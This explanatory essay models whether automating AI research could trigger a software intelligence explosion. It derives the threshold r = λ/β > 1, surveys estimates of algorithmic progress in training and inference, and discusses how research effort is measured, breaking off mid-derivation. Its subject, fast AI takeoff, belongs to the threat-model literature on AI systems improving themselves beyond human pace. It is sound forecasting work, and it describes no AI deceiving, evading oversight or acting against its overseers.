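# Estimating the returns to AI research and the likelihood of fast takeoff

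## The feedback loop and the threshold for acceleration

The returns to AI research are the improvement in AI software that a given increase in research effort brings. Economists have estimated similar quantities for crops, medicines and computer chips. The returns matter especially in AI because AI systems may come to do the research themselves. Better software would then mean more and better researchers, who would improve the software further, and progress could accelerate. Progress could also slow down, since the easy improvements tend to come first and later ones take more work. Whether it accelerates or slows depends largely on how high the returns are.

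AI progress has two sources, more compute and better software. Compute is the processing power that chips supply for training and running AI systems, and it grows when developers spend more or chips get better. Software, in this literature, means nearly everything except the chips, including the training algorithms, the design of the neural network, the data, and the tools around a finished model. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives an example of each. GPT-3 was basically a scaled-up version of the language model GPT-2, and the extra compute let it write working code, whereas GPT-2 had mostly produced nonsense. ChatGPT came from modifying an existing model, GPT-3.5, so that it could hold a useful conversation.

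Both sources could feed back into research, but at very different speeds. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company can put an improved AI system to work on the next one almost at once, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction. Much of the literature therefore examines whether progress would keep accelerating through better software alone if AI systems did all the research and the stock of chips stayed fixed. Forethought calls that outcome a software intelligence explosion. Full automation of research is less remote than it was, since AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, though writing code is only a part of research.

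### Where the idea comes from

The mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument for an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design better machines than people can, and an explosion would unquestionably follow. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that the argument assumes, without saying so, that the first machine builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better at designing machines than the last. Good gave no reason why the improvements should not shrink at each step. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, arguing that a machine may be able to improve on itself without causing an explosion if ideas become harder to find or some other input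 runs short.

Economists developed the tools for weighing improvement against difficulty. In 1995 Charles Jones published a model of growth in which ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. Growth therefore keeps slowing if the number of researchers is fixed, and stays steady only if that number grows steadily. Such models can explain why growth stayed roughly constant through the twentieth century even though the number of researchers rose exponentially. In Jones's account, the additional researchers came from a rising population.

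In the past, knowledge and population each raised the other. Michael Kremer, in a 1993 study that Ord summarises, found that growth rates had climbed over the last million years roughly in proportion to the number of people alive. AI could restore such a loop, because people can manufacture digital workers. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) finds that the standard growth models, including those like Jones's, generally produce explosive growth once society can add to its labour force by reinvesting what it makes.

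In 2017, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out the conditions under which automation by AI could make economic growth accelerate or explode. Tom Davidson followed in 2023 with an early formal model of how AI itself might take off. Cunningham and colleagues treat these two works as the foundation of the economics literature on the subject.

### What the model measures

Software efficiency, written A, is inversely proportional to the compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of AI performance. If a given test score once took 1,000 chips running for a month and now takes 500, A has doubled. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency, so a developer with 10,000 chips and doubled efficiency has as much effective compute as one with 20,000 chips and the old software.

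Efficiency is an imperfect measure of progress because much of a new system's value comes from doing things no earlier system did at any price. Forethought counts a new capability as a doubling of software if it raises the AI's total cognitive output as much as a doubling of efficiency would. This convention makes the arithmetic possible, but nobody has a reliable way to apply it to an actual model. Chan and colleagues concede that it is unclear how to weigh the two kinds of improvement against each other in A.

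Research effort, written R, is the combined input to AI research from human researchers, AI researchers and experiments. Combining these into one number requires knowing how well each can replace the others, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, as car bodies and engines are. When σ is infinite, one input can fully replace another at a constant rate. Only when σ is below 1 does adding more of one input while another stays fixed eventually stop helping, because the scarcer input limits output. An extreme case would be a million AI researchers with no computers to run their experiments on.

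### The law of motion

Jones's equation for the growth of ideas, applied to AI software, is

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

The left side is the absolute rate at which software efficiency is rising at a given moment. On the right, δ is a constant that represents research productivity and makes the units match. The two exponents are the most important parameters.

The duplication parameter λ measures how much the pace of research increases when more people or machines work at the same time. If λ were 1, doubling the effort would double the pace. Economists usually expect λ to be below 1, because researchers repeat each other's work and get in each other's way (the "stepping on toes" effect). With λ = 0.6, doubling the effort raises the pace by about 52 per cent, and ten times the effort gives about four times the pace.

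The difficulty parameter β describes how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better, an effect economists call "fishing out". Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns absolute speed into a proportional growth rate:

(1/A) dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(−β)

If β were zero, constant research effort would keep efficiency growing at a constant percentage rate. With β = 0.5, the growth rate falls by 29 per cent each time efficiency doubles, and so halves after two doublings, unless research effort rises to compensate.

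The returns to research, r, combine the exponents λ and β. If research effort grows steadily, as it has while the field has been hiring, efficiency grows at a constant rate only when A^β, which slows growth, rises as fast as R^λ, which speeds it up. Doubling effort multiplies R^λ by 2^λ, and efficiency must double λ/β times to multiply A^β by the same amount. So r = λ/β, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. (Under steady growth, cumulative and current effort double equally often.) Nicholas Bloom and colleagues used this ratio in a 2020 study of research productivity across industries, and later writers on AI adopted it.

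This definition doesn't depend on who does the research, so a model of AI research can use a value of r estimated from decades of human work. But this makes the large assumption that AI effort meets the same obstacles human effort did.

### Closing the loop

Now let AI systems do all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling the efficiency of the software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers of the same quality, so effort is proportional to efficiency:

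R = cA

Here c stands for the compute that runs the researchers. Substituting this for R in the law of motion gives

dA/dt = δ (cA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ c^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

(1/A) dA/dt = δ c^λ A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the exponent λ − β is positive and the growth rate rises as efficiency rises; if λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. Since β is positive, λ exceeds β exactly when r = λ/β exceeds 1, so the threshold for acceleration is r = 1. The same condition appears in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* and in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which adds that the model behind it is highly simplistic. Ord reaches it as well, but he uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, which generally has a different value from λ/β but crosses 1 at the same point.

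Forethought illustrates the feedback loop with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen. The two researchers need three months for the six papers, and the four researchers who follow need four and a half months for the eighteen. Progress slows because the work triples each time while the workforce only doubles. If each doubling instead takes one and a half times as many papers as the last, the intervals are 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1. Both versions have diminishing returns, but progress accelerates only if the work per doubling grows by less than a factor of two. The toy researchers never duplicate one another's work, so λ is 1, and r is about 0.63 in the first version and about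 1.7 in the second.

The step R = cA relies on several assumptions, including full automation of AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two ways in which AI progress feeds AI research. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the research output per unit of compute on the tasks AI already does. Gains in efficiency work like population growth among automated researchers. The equation R = cA includes these gains but treats capability as complete, meaning that AI can already do every research task.

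The equation also depends on which kind of efficiency improves. Running more copies of an AI researcher on the same chips requires more efficient inference, meaning that a trained model takes less compute to operate. More efficient training instead lets a developer train a more capable model on the same chips. Chan and colleagues show that R is still proportional to A in this case if the effective number of researchers rises in line with the gains in training efficiency, an assumption they call potentially questionable. It could fail in either direction. For example, a vast number of mediocre researchers may never do what one brilliant researcher can, in which case capability gains would matter more than the equation implies.

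Finally, R = cA includes only thinking, so in terms of σ it assumes that abundant thinking can replace scarce experiments. Epoch AI warns that experiments probably matter a great deal too, and that better software elsewhere may not make them much cheaper. If so, the model overstates the case for acceleration.

### Direction and speed

The table illustrates the threshold with λ fixed at 0.6 and β chosen so that r is 0.8, 1 or 1.2. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), and therefore the time the next doubling takes by 2^(β−λ). Ten doublings are roughly a thousandfold gain. The last column assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

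| r | β | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Doubling time after ten doublings | Time to complete ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 11% longer | 2.8 times the first | 8.3 years |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | the same | the same as the first | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.50 | 7% shorter | half the first | 3.7 years |

The value of r determines only whether the pace of progress rises or falls. The size of the change depends on λ − β, which equals λ(1 − 1/r), so a given r has milder effects when λ is small. In the earlier example of r = 1.2, ten doublings reduce the doubling time to 71 per cent of its starting value if λ = 0.3, 50 per cent if λ = 0.6, and 32 per cent if λ = 1. A study that reports r without λ therefore doesn't provide enough information to forecast how strongly the pace will change.

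If r is only somewhat above 1, progress can also accelerate too gradually to be called an explosion. For progress to become ten times as fast, efficiency has to rise by a factor of 10^(1/(λ−β)). In the bottom row of the table, λ − β is 0.1, so the factor is ten billion. It is far from obvious that software on fixed chips has that much room for improvement. Chan and colleagues use a difference of 0.39, the average of one set of estimates for three fields of AI, which requires a gain of less than 400-fold.

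Takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI passes from one stated capability level to a much higher one, also depends on the starting pace. The levels differ between models. Here the lower level is full automation of AI research, and the higher one is a thousandfold gain in software efficiency after that. If the first doubling takes one month instead of six, every time in the last column is divided by six, so the gain takes about 17 months at r = 0.8 and about seven and a half months at r = 1.2. A fizzle that starts fast can therefore reach the higher level sooner than an explosion that starts slowly, at least over this range. In Forethought's illustration, r is 0.7, λ is in effect 1, and the first doubling takes a month. The next ones take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Although progress is slowing, software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year, starting when AI can already do all of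 AI research. Forethought very roughly likens this improvement to the recent yearly gain from software and hardware together.

People who argue about "fast takeoff" are therefore often arguing about two matters at once, the pace just after automation and what happens to that pace later. Only the second depends on whether r exceeds 1. (Estimates of r for AI and related software fall on both sides of it.)

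### A jump, a rising rate and infinity

Automation could raise the rate of AI progress once without causing sustained acceleration. If research effort rises tenfold and then stays constant, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the growth rate immediately becomes about four times what it was. Growing difficulty then slows progress, and the growth rate returns to its old level after four more doublings of efficiency. Software still ends up further ahead than it would have been without the extra effort.

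The real jump might be much bigger than tenfold. Chan and colleagues estimate how large an AI workforce one developer's chips could run. They divide OpenAI's capacity, which they put at about 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or a piece of one), by the roughly 500,000 tokens that models produced on a research benchmark in runs of up to eight hours. The result is equivalent to about 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands whom the leading companies employ, though the estimate could be ten times too high or too low. It assumes that AI systems as good as human experts will need no more computation than today's systems do. Forethought raises the possibility that the first such systems will need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million of them would do the work of only a few thousand people. Better software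 would then reduce the computation they need.

A growth rate that keeps rising, unlike a one-time jump of any size, requires a feedback loop in which each gain in software enlarges the effort that produces the next. Cunningham and colleagues use the term self-sustaining acceleration for a growth rate that rises with the level of technology even though outside inputs such as human labour and compute do not grow. They state the condition for it in terms of elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in an output that follows a one per cent change in an input. A one per cent rise in A must raise dA/dt by more than one per cent, counting every path by which A has an effect. The automated version of Jones's equation has two such paths. The existing stock of ideas contributes 1 − β and the enlarged AI workforce contributes λ, so the sum exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β.

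The more general statement is useful because it holds even if the exponents change. Cunningham and colleagues expect them to change, and think AI progress may come in spurts. If AI helps to improve one of two algorithms that each use half the compute, progress on that algorithm can accelerate for a while. But even reducing its compute use to zero would only double overall efficiency, so the acceleration may not last into the next year.

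If r stays above 1, the simple equation gives infinite growth in finite time, because each doubling takes a constant fraction of the time the previous one took, and infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. At r = 1.2 and λ = 0.6, with a first doubling of six months, the total is about seven and a half years. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simple case in 1985. If AIs did the work of making computers faster, and ran on those computers, then a first doubling of speed that took two years would be followed by a second that took one year, a third that took half a year, and so on, with speed becoming infinite by the end of the fourth year.

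Ord, who retells Solomonoff's example, is not sure that anyone in the field believes such a thing will happen. There are good reasons to doubt it. A fixed stock of chips can perform only so many operations a second, and even an optimal algorithm can get only so much out of each one. As software approaches that limit, r has to fall below 1, and at the limit it is zero because further research no longer helps. Some problems also have to be solved in order, so extra researchers have to wait. The equation leaves out these constraints, so it describes only the middle of the process, just as exponential growth describes bacteria in a dish only until the food runs short.

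Ord adds a limit that applies even if the ceiling on software is very high. Differential equations treat feedback as continuous, but a real AI system has to finish an improvement before the next system can build on it. He calls the length of one trip around this loop the generation time. If the generation time has a minimum, even a very short one, only finitely many trips fit into a finite period. Each trip brings a finite gain, so growth cannot reach infinity in that period, no matter how fast the gains grow. Some of today's loops are long because a training run for a leading model can take three months or more. If the loop shortened towards a minimum while each trip multiplied A by a constant factor, growth would speed up for a time and then settle into an exponential, with each trip taking about the minimum time, until A neared the ceiling on software.

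A rising growth rate is therefore not evidence of an approaching singularity, the point where a curve becomes vertical. Ord gives the example of a measure of AI capability that grows 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the month after. If the pattern continued, the measure would eventually exceed any exponential curve but remain finite at every date. Even without a singularity, a few years' worth of progress in a few months would be momentous.

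Researchers define "intelligence explosion" differently, so two people could look at the same forecast and disagree about whether it contains one. Cunningham and colleagues use the term only for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Chan and colleagues use it to mean that AI compresses years of advances into months or less, which could happen for a while after a large enough jump, without any lasting acceleration. Forethought's definition of a software intelligence explosion requires progress to accelerate on fixed hardware, but not to reach any particular speed.

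### Fixed compute and growing compute

Models of the loop fall into two families. Software-centric models hold compute fixed, as the derivation above does, to test whether software progress can accelerate on its own. Compute-centric models, of which Davidson's 2023 model is an early example, let the stock of chips grow because investors keep buying them, AI improves chip design and manufacture, or AI raises economic output, which funds more chips. The threshold matters somewhat less in the second family. If c doubles at regular intervals and r = 0.8, software growth can settle at a constant rate instead of fizzling out, with four doublings of efficiency for every doubling of compute. Epoch AI therefore describes the fixed-compute assumption as conservative. The chip stock will probably keep growing when AI takes over the research, so an r below 1 would rule out a software intelligence explosion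 but not an acceleration in which chips and software grow together.

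## How fast AI software has been improving

Estimating r from past data requires two growth rates, one for software efficiency and one for research effort. Nobody observes software efficiency directly, so researchers fix a level of performance and track how much compute developers needed to reach it in successive years. Published annual rates range from less than 10 per cent to a factor of 60. Some of that spread is noise, but much of it comes from studies measuring different things. Some of the gains they measure would not carry over to a feedback loop on a fixed stock of chips.

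### Image classifiers

Hernandez and Brown made an early measurement of this kind in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They rebuilt 15 popular models and found that by 2019 a developer could match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, with 44 times less compute. Efficiency had therefore doubled about every 16 months.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, showed that choosing an easier or harder performance target could change the estimated pace of software progress by about a factor of ten. An old design can often reach an easy target with somewhat more compute, so newer designs seem to save little. The old design might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard target, so the saving looks enormous.

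Erdil and Besiroglu therefore fitted a statistical model to data on 124 image classifiers rather than relying on a single target. In the model, accuracy depends on effective compute and effective data, each of which grows with the actual amount used and with the calendar year. They compared the effect of a year with the effect of extra compute to work out how much compute a year of better algorithms was worth. They estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy had halved every nine months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4 to 25 months. They found no clear improvement in how well the classifiers used data.

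### Language models up to 2023

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, took a similar approach to pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. They used 231 models from 2012 to 2023, with scores on three standard collections of text. The score is a loss, which measures how badly a model predicts, so lower is better. In simplified notation, they fitted

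loss = a N^(−p) e^(−mt) + b D^(−q) e^(−nt)

Here N is the number of parameters (the network's adjustable values), D is the amount of training text, t is time in years, and the other letters are constants estimated from the data. The first term is the part of the loss due to the model being too small, and the second is the part due to too little text. The exponentials represent better algorithms, which give a later model a lower loss for the same N and D.

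The formula implies that the effective number of parameters doubles every (p/m) ln 2 years and effective data doubles every (q/n) ln 2 years. Pretraining compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data, so the two growth rates add. For example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

Ho and colleagues estimated from real data that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. They tried about 90 versions of the formula, and the ten that predicted best gave a median of 7.8 months and a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. Extrapolated over 2014 to 2023, the trend implies that the compute needed fell about 22,000-fold. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same years and contributed more to the improvement in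 models.

Later studies still start from this estimate, but its data end in 2023. The method covers only pretraining and can't distinguish better algorithms from better training text. Ho and colleagues also warned against the long extrapolation, since their dataset contains no gain as large as 10,000-fold.

Better algorithms and bigger budgets also arrived together, so a regression may attribute the effect of one to the other. Parker Whitfill argued in a 2025 note that correcting for this bias could reduce the estimated gain over a decade by about a factor of ten, which would lower the annual improvement from about 2.7-fold to about 2.1-fold. A deeper problem is the assumption that software progress saves the same proportion of compute in training runs of every size.

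### Gains that depend on scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption by training older designs with and without particular innovations. They describe each innovation by a function f(C). If the old method needs compute C to reach a given loss, the new method needs C/f(C). An innovation is independent of scale if f is constant, but if f rises with C, developers who train larger models gain more from it.

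Their first experiments used a small Transformer, a network design from 2017 that became dominant in language modelling. They changed one component at a time, such as the way the network encodes word order or the procedure that adjusts its parameters. Most components gave less than a twofold improvement. The gains also overlapped, so although multiplying them predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, a common design before the Transformer, combining the components gave 7.9-fold. Even with allowances for better data and other innovations they didn't test, the total at small scale was about 76-fold, far below 22,000.

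They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes, from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each family:

loss − 1.9 = k C^(−s)

The 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and k is a constant. The exponent s describes how quickly the rest of the loss falls as compute grows. It was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for a Transformer with older components and 0.093 for a modern Transformer. So switching from LSTMs to Transformers raised the exponent a lot, and improvements to the Transformer hardly changed it.

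A small difference in slope has a large effect over a wide range of compute. To match the Transformer's loss, the LSTM's compute has to grow as the Transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. Each hundredfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage in compute efficiency by roughly six.

The other innovation that depends on scale is Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to the advice on how to enlarge a model. The early advice put too much of any extra compute into bigger networks and too little into more text. Chinchilla scaling recommended growing both equally. At large scales, the waste from following the old advice grows with the size of the training run.

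Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a notable training run in 2023. At that scale, the switch to Transformers gives a 352-fold gain, Chinchilla scaling gives 3.7-fold, and everything that doesn't depend on scale gives only about 2.6-fold. These multiply to a gain of about 3,360-fold from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* quotes the total from the study's first version, which was 6,930-fold, also with about 2.6-fold independent of scale. At 10^16 operations, the gain could be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law would give over ten years.

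The extrapolation is long, because the 2023 figure is at least ten thousand times the compute used in the experiments. If the gap between the two slopes is 25 per cent smaller or larger than measured, the total could be as low as 485-fold or as high as 35,860-fold. LSTMs might also scale better if researchers tuned them as carefully as they have tuned Transformers. In the variations tested in the study, though, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

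Scale dependence also makes the measured rate depend on which design the models are compared with. Suppose developers train a series of models with more and more compute, all using the same design, a Transformer that activates only part of its network for each word. Their efficiency grows about 63 per cent a year compared with LSTMs, but stays at about twice that of ordinary Transformers. Both figures are correct, so measured efficiency can grow even when developers invent nothing after the first model.

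### What would continue on fixed compute

Part of the historical trend in software progress would stop if compute stopped growing. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 77-fold at 2017 levels of compute and had grown to at least 352-fold by 2023 because developers were training larger models. That increase appears in the data as software progress. A takeoff model that holds the chips fixed but uses the historical rate of software progress therefore includes some of the effect of compute growth, which it is supposed to exclude.

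On the most pessimistic reading, only the 2.6-fold part would continue. Over eleven years that is about 9 per cent a year, so efficiency would take eight years to double. But an innovation that works best at large scale doesn't need the scale to keep growing. A developer with 2023's chips in 2012 could have gained about 1,300-fold in efficiency by inventing the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling early. Together, all the innovations in the study average out to an efficiency gain of about 2.1-fold a year over the eleven years at the 2023 scale, and about 1.3-fold a year at 10^16 operations. A loop that began today would run on a very large stock of chips, even if that stock never grew.

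The main question is whether AI researchers could find an innovation as important as the Transformer without more compute. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a scale-dependent innovation may look unimpressive in small experiments, or even do worse than the old method, so a shortage of compute could prevent researchers from discovering it as well as using it. Two changes account for most of a decade's progress, so the average rate over that decade is weak evidence of when a third will come.

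Some evidence suggests that progress within the Transformer family has been faster than these experiments imply. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, itself a Transformer, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. This is hard to reconcile with a scale-independent gain of 2.6-fold in eleven years. Better data and innovations since 2023 may explain part of the difference. Programming techniques that keep chips busier may also contribute, since they save time without reducing the number of operations. Faster chips can reduce training time too, so the 700-fold figure is a rough measure of software progress.

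### The cost of running models

The loop also depends on the efficiency of inference, which affects how many AI researchers a stock of chips can run. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated this efficiency in *The Price of Progress*, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They calculated each model's cost on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the lowest available price per token. They then regressed this cost on the model's score and the date to estimate how much the cost of a constant score fell each year. They included only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

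On GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, the cost fell 5.3-fold a year. Cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins explain some of that. To limit the effect of margins, the study looked separately at open-weight models. Anyone can download and host these, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. Their cost fell 4.6-fold a year, or 3.22-fold after excluding hardware improvements, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.54 to 6.75. A benchmark of competition mathematics gave almost the same result.

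The estimate rests on 35 price observations and depends heavily on the filter. Across all 72 observations of open-weight models, the adjusted factor is 0.85, meaning the cost of a given score rose slightly, though the interval of 0.43 to 1.70 is also consistent with no change. Gundlach and colleagues reply that many of the excluded models were designed for something else, such as speed. That is reasonable, and a developer running AI researchers would choose the most efficient model available. But keeping only models with a better score or a lower cost also makes the data more likely to show a fall in cost.

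Developers can also reduce the compute needed for inference by using more in training. They can distill a large model, training a smaller one on its outputs, or train a small model for much longer than would otherwise make sense. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold takes roughly ten to a hundred times as much training compute. With a fixed stock of chips, that extra training would displace other work. Some of the 3.22-fold improvement therefore comes from trading more training compute for less inference compute, and only the rest is a net gain.

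### Finished models

Estimates of pretraining progress leave out what developers do afterwards, including reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This work has become much more important since 2023. By one estimate, the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have, although these models also cost more to run.

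Several broader estimates are meant to include such gains. In *Forecasting AI time horizon under compute slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. They assumed that growth in time horizons is proportional to growth in effective compute, and estimated algorithmic progress at about 3.6-fold a year, with a 95 per cent interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

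*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many benchmarks into a single capability scale. It attributes 0.30 units of yearly improvement to software and 0.27 to compute. Training compute was growing about 4.5-fold a year, so a year of software improvement was equivalent to increasing compute roughly fivefold. The paper's direct estimate is about 6-fold, with very wide uncertainty. Ho's 2026 estimate was higher, at about 10-fold.

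The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. It estimated that the compute needed to match what earlier models could do falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year, a measure known as catch-up progress. At that pace, a capability that took 10,000 chips to produce would take about 170 to 625 chips a year later.

The table converts all these rates to log points a year, the natural logarithm of the annual factor. A rate of 0.69 means one doubling a year, and 1.39 means two. Intervals are 95 per cent unless marked otherwise.

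| Estimate | What it covers | Factor per year | Log points a year | Interval, log points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* | Training image classifiers to AlexNet's level, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | 0.52 | none |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Training image classifiers, from 2012 | 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.33 to 2.08 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, including data quality, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 0.99 | 0.58 to 1.85 |
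| Gundlach and colleagues, all innovations | Pretraining at 2023 scale, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 0.74 | 0.56 to 0.95 (25 per cent change in slope gap) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, scale-independent part | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 1.1 | 0.09 | none |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Training time to GPT-2's level, 2019–2026 | 2.5 | 0.94 | none |
| Gundlach and colleagues, prices | Inference on GPQA Diamond, net of hardware, 2024–2025 | 3.2 | 1.17 | 0.43 to 1.91 (90 per cent) |
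| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Algorithmic progress behind time horizons | 3.6 | 1.27 | 0.67 to 3.61 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Capability of finished models | about 6 | 1.79 | very wide |
| Ho, 2026 | Software progress, broad estimate | about 10 | 2.30 | none |
| MIRI | Catch-up progress | 16 to 60 | 2.77 to 4.09 | none |

### Frontier and catch-up progress

The highest rates in the table do not show that the leading developers improve their own software 16-fold or more each year. Frontier progress is the gain in what a leading developer can do with a given amount of compute. It would equal catch-up progress if every innovation saved the same proportion of compute at every scale and all developers had the same training material. Innovations that save a larger proportion of compute at larger scales help the frontier most, so measurements on small models can understate frontier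 progress. Distillation speeds up catch-up progress relative to frontier progress, because a follower can train on the outputs of a better model, while the leader has no better model to copy.

Both catch-up and frontier progress could matter to the loop. A company that wants more copies of an AI researcher with a given level of skill can get them through catch-up progress in inference, including by distilling its own best model. But once a small model has learned everything it can from a larger one, it needs a better teacher model to improve further. Building that teacher on the same chips takes frontier progress, so a catch-up rate of 16-fold or more doesn't measure the long-run growth of A.

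A model with fixed chips would ideally use the rate of frontier progress on a constant amount of compute, but none of these studies measures it. Modelers usually substitute the pretraining and inference estimates near 1 log point a year. These come from different data and roughly agree, although the pretraining figure includes gains from growing compute and the inference figure depends on which models the study kept. The true rate could plausibly be half as high, or about twice as high if work after pretraining contributes as much as the broader estimates suggest.

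## Estimates of r and why they differ

The simplest estimate of r divides the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Data on pretraining and inference put the first rate near 1 log point a year, give or take a factor of two. Reasonable measures of research effort, such as those based on company payrolls or paper authorship, differ about as much as estimates of software progress do. Switching from one measure to another can move r from below 1 to well above it.

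### The ratio method

Let g_A be the growth rate of software efficiency and g_R the growth rate of research effort, both in log points a year. The law of motion sets g_A equal to δ R^λ A^(−β). Taking logarithms, and then differentiating with respect to time, gives

ln g_A = ln δ + λ ln R − β ln A

d(ln g_A)/dt = λ g_R − β g_A

If software efficiency grows at a steady rate, the left side of the second equation is zero. Then λ g_R = β g_A, and so

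r = λ/β = g_A / g_R

For example, if efficiency doubles every eight months and effort doubles every twelve, r is 1.5. The calculation needs only the two average growth rates, not separate estimates of λ or β. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) calls this the naive method and recommends it only for rough calculations.

The method fails when growth is not steady. Rearranging the second equation gives the size of the error:

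r = g_A / g_R + [1/(β g_R)] × d(ln g_A)/dt

The ratio therefore underestimates r while software growth is speeding up and overestimates it while growth is slowing down. If β is 0.5, effort grows by 0.86 log points a year, and the rate of software growth rises by 10 per cent a year, the true r is about 0.23 higher than the ratio. Most studies of software progress report only an average rate over several years, so researchers usually can't tell whether the ratio needs correcting.

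Growth is especially likely to be unsteady after a change in hiring. If research effort starts growing faster, software growth moves gradually towards a new steady rate of r × g_R. Close to that rate, the remaining gap halves every ln 2/(λ g_R) years. With effort growing at 0.86 log points a year, the gap halves in about 1.3 years if λ is 0.6 and 2.7 years if λ is 0.3. AI companies began hiring much faster after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, so a ratio calculated from the years just after that may not have reached its steady value. Erdil and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, proving that the ratio comes close to the true r when λ is large and effort rises throughout.

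### Measuring research effort

Effort enters the ratio only through its growth rate, so a measure that misses half of all researchers doesn't bias the ratio if the missing half grows at the same rate as the rest. The ratio is biased if the missing part grows faster or slower.

One way to measure research input is to count the different authors who publish on a subject each year, as Erdil and colleagues did using OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research. Such counts go back decades and allow comparisons between fields. But they leave out researchers at companies that keep their methods secret, and they don't include the computers that researchers used.

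Company headcount is a more direct measure of the work that produces leading models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reproduces 2025 estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated that OpenAI's staff had grown by 0.85 log points a year since late 2022, or about 2.3-fold. In Epoch AI's data, AI companies' headcount grew about 2.4-fold a year over the same period. The paper uses 0.86 log points a year.

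Measuring research effort by headcount can bias estimates of r in either direction. A company's total headcount includes sales and support staff, so the estimate is too low if those departments have grown faster than research. It is also too low if new recruits are less productive than the first few dozen researchers, because effective effort has then grown more slowly than staff. Headcount also leaves out the work done by AI systems. That was reasonable while they did little of it, but as they do more, total effort grows faster than the number of employees and the estimate becomes too high.

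A larger difficulty is deciding where to draw the boundary of the field. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also reports that research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector grow by only about 23 per cent a year, or 0.21 log points, a quarter of the rate inside the leading companies. Erdil and colleagues describe this as a general problem in young fields, because a narrow group starts from a low base and can grow much faster than the wider community whose ideas it uses. Bloom and colleagues dropped several industries from their study of research productivity for a similar reason. For example, they had a good record of the falling price of light, but could not assemble one series for all the research that contributed to it, which included work on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs.

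The third option adds the compute that researchers use for experiments. If g_L is the growth of staff, g_K the growth of experiment compute, and w the weight on compute, then

g_R = w g_K + (1 − w) g_L

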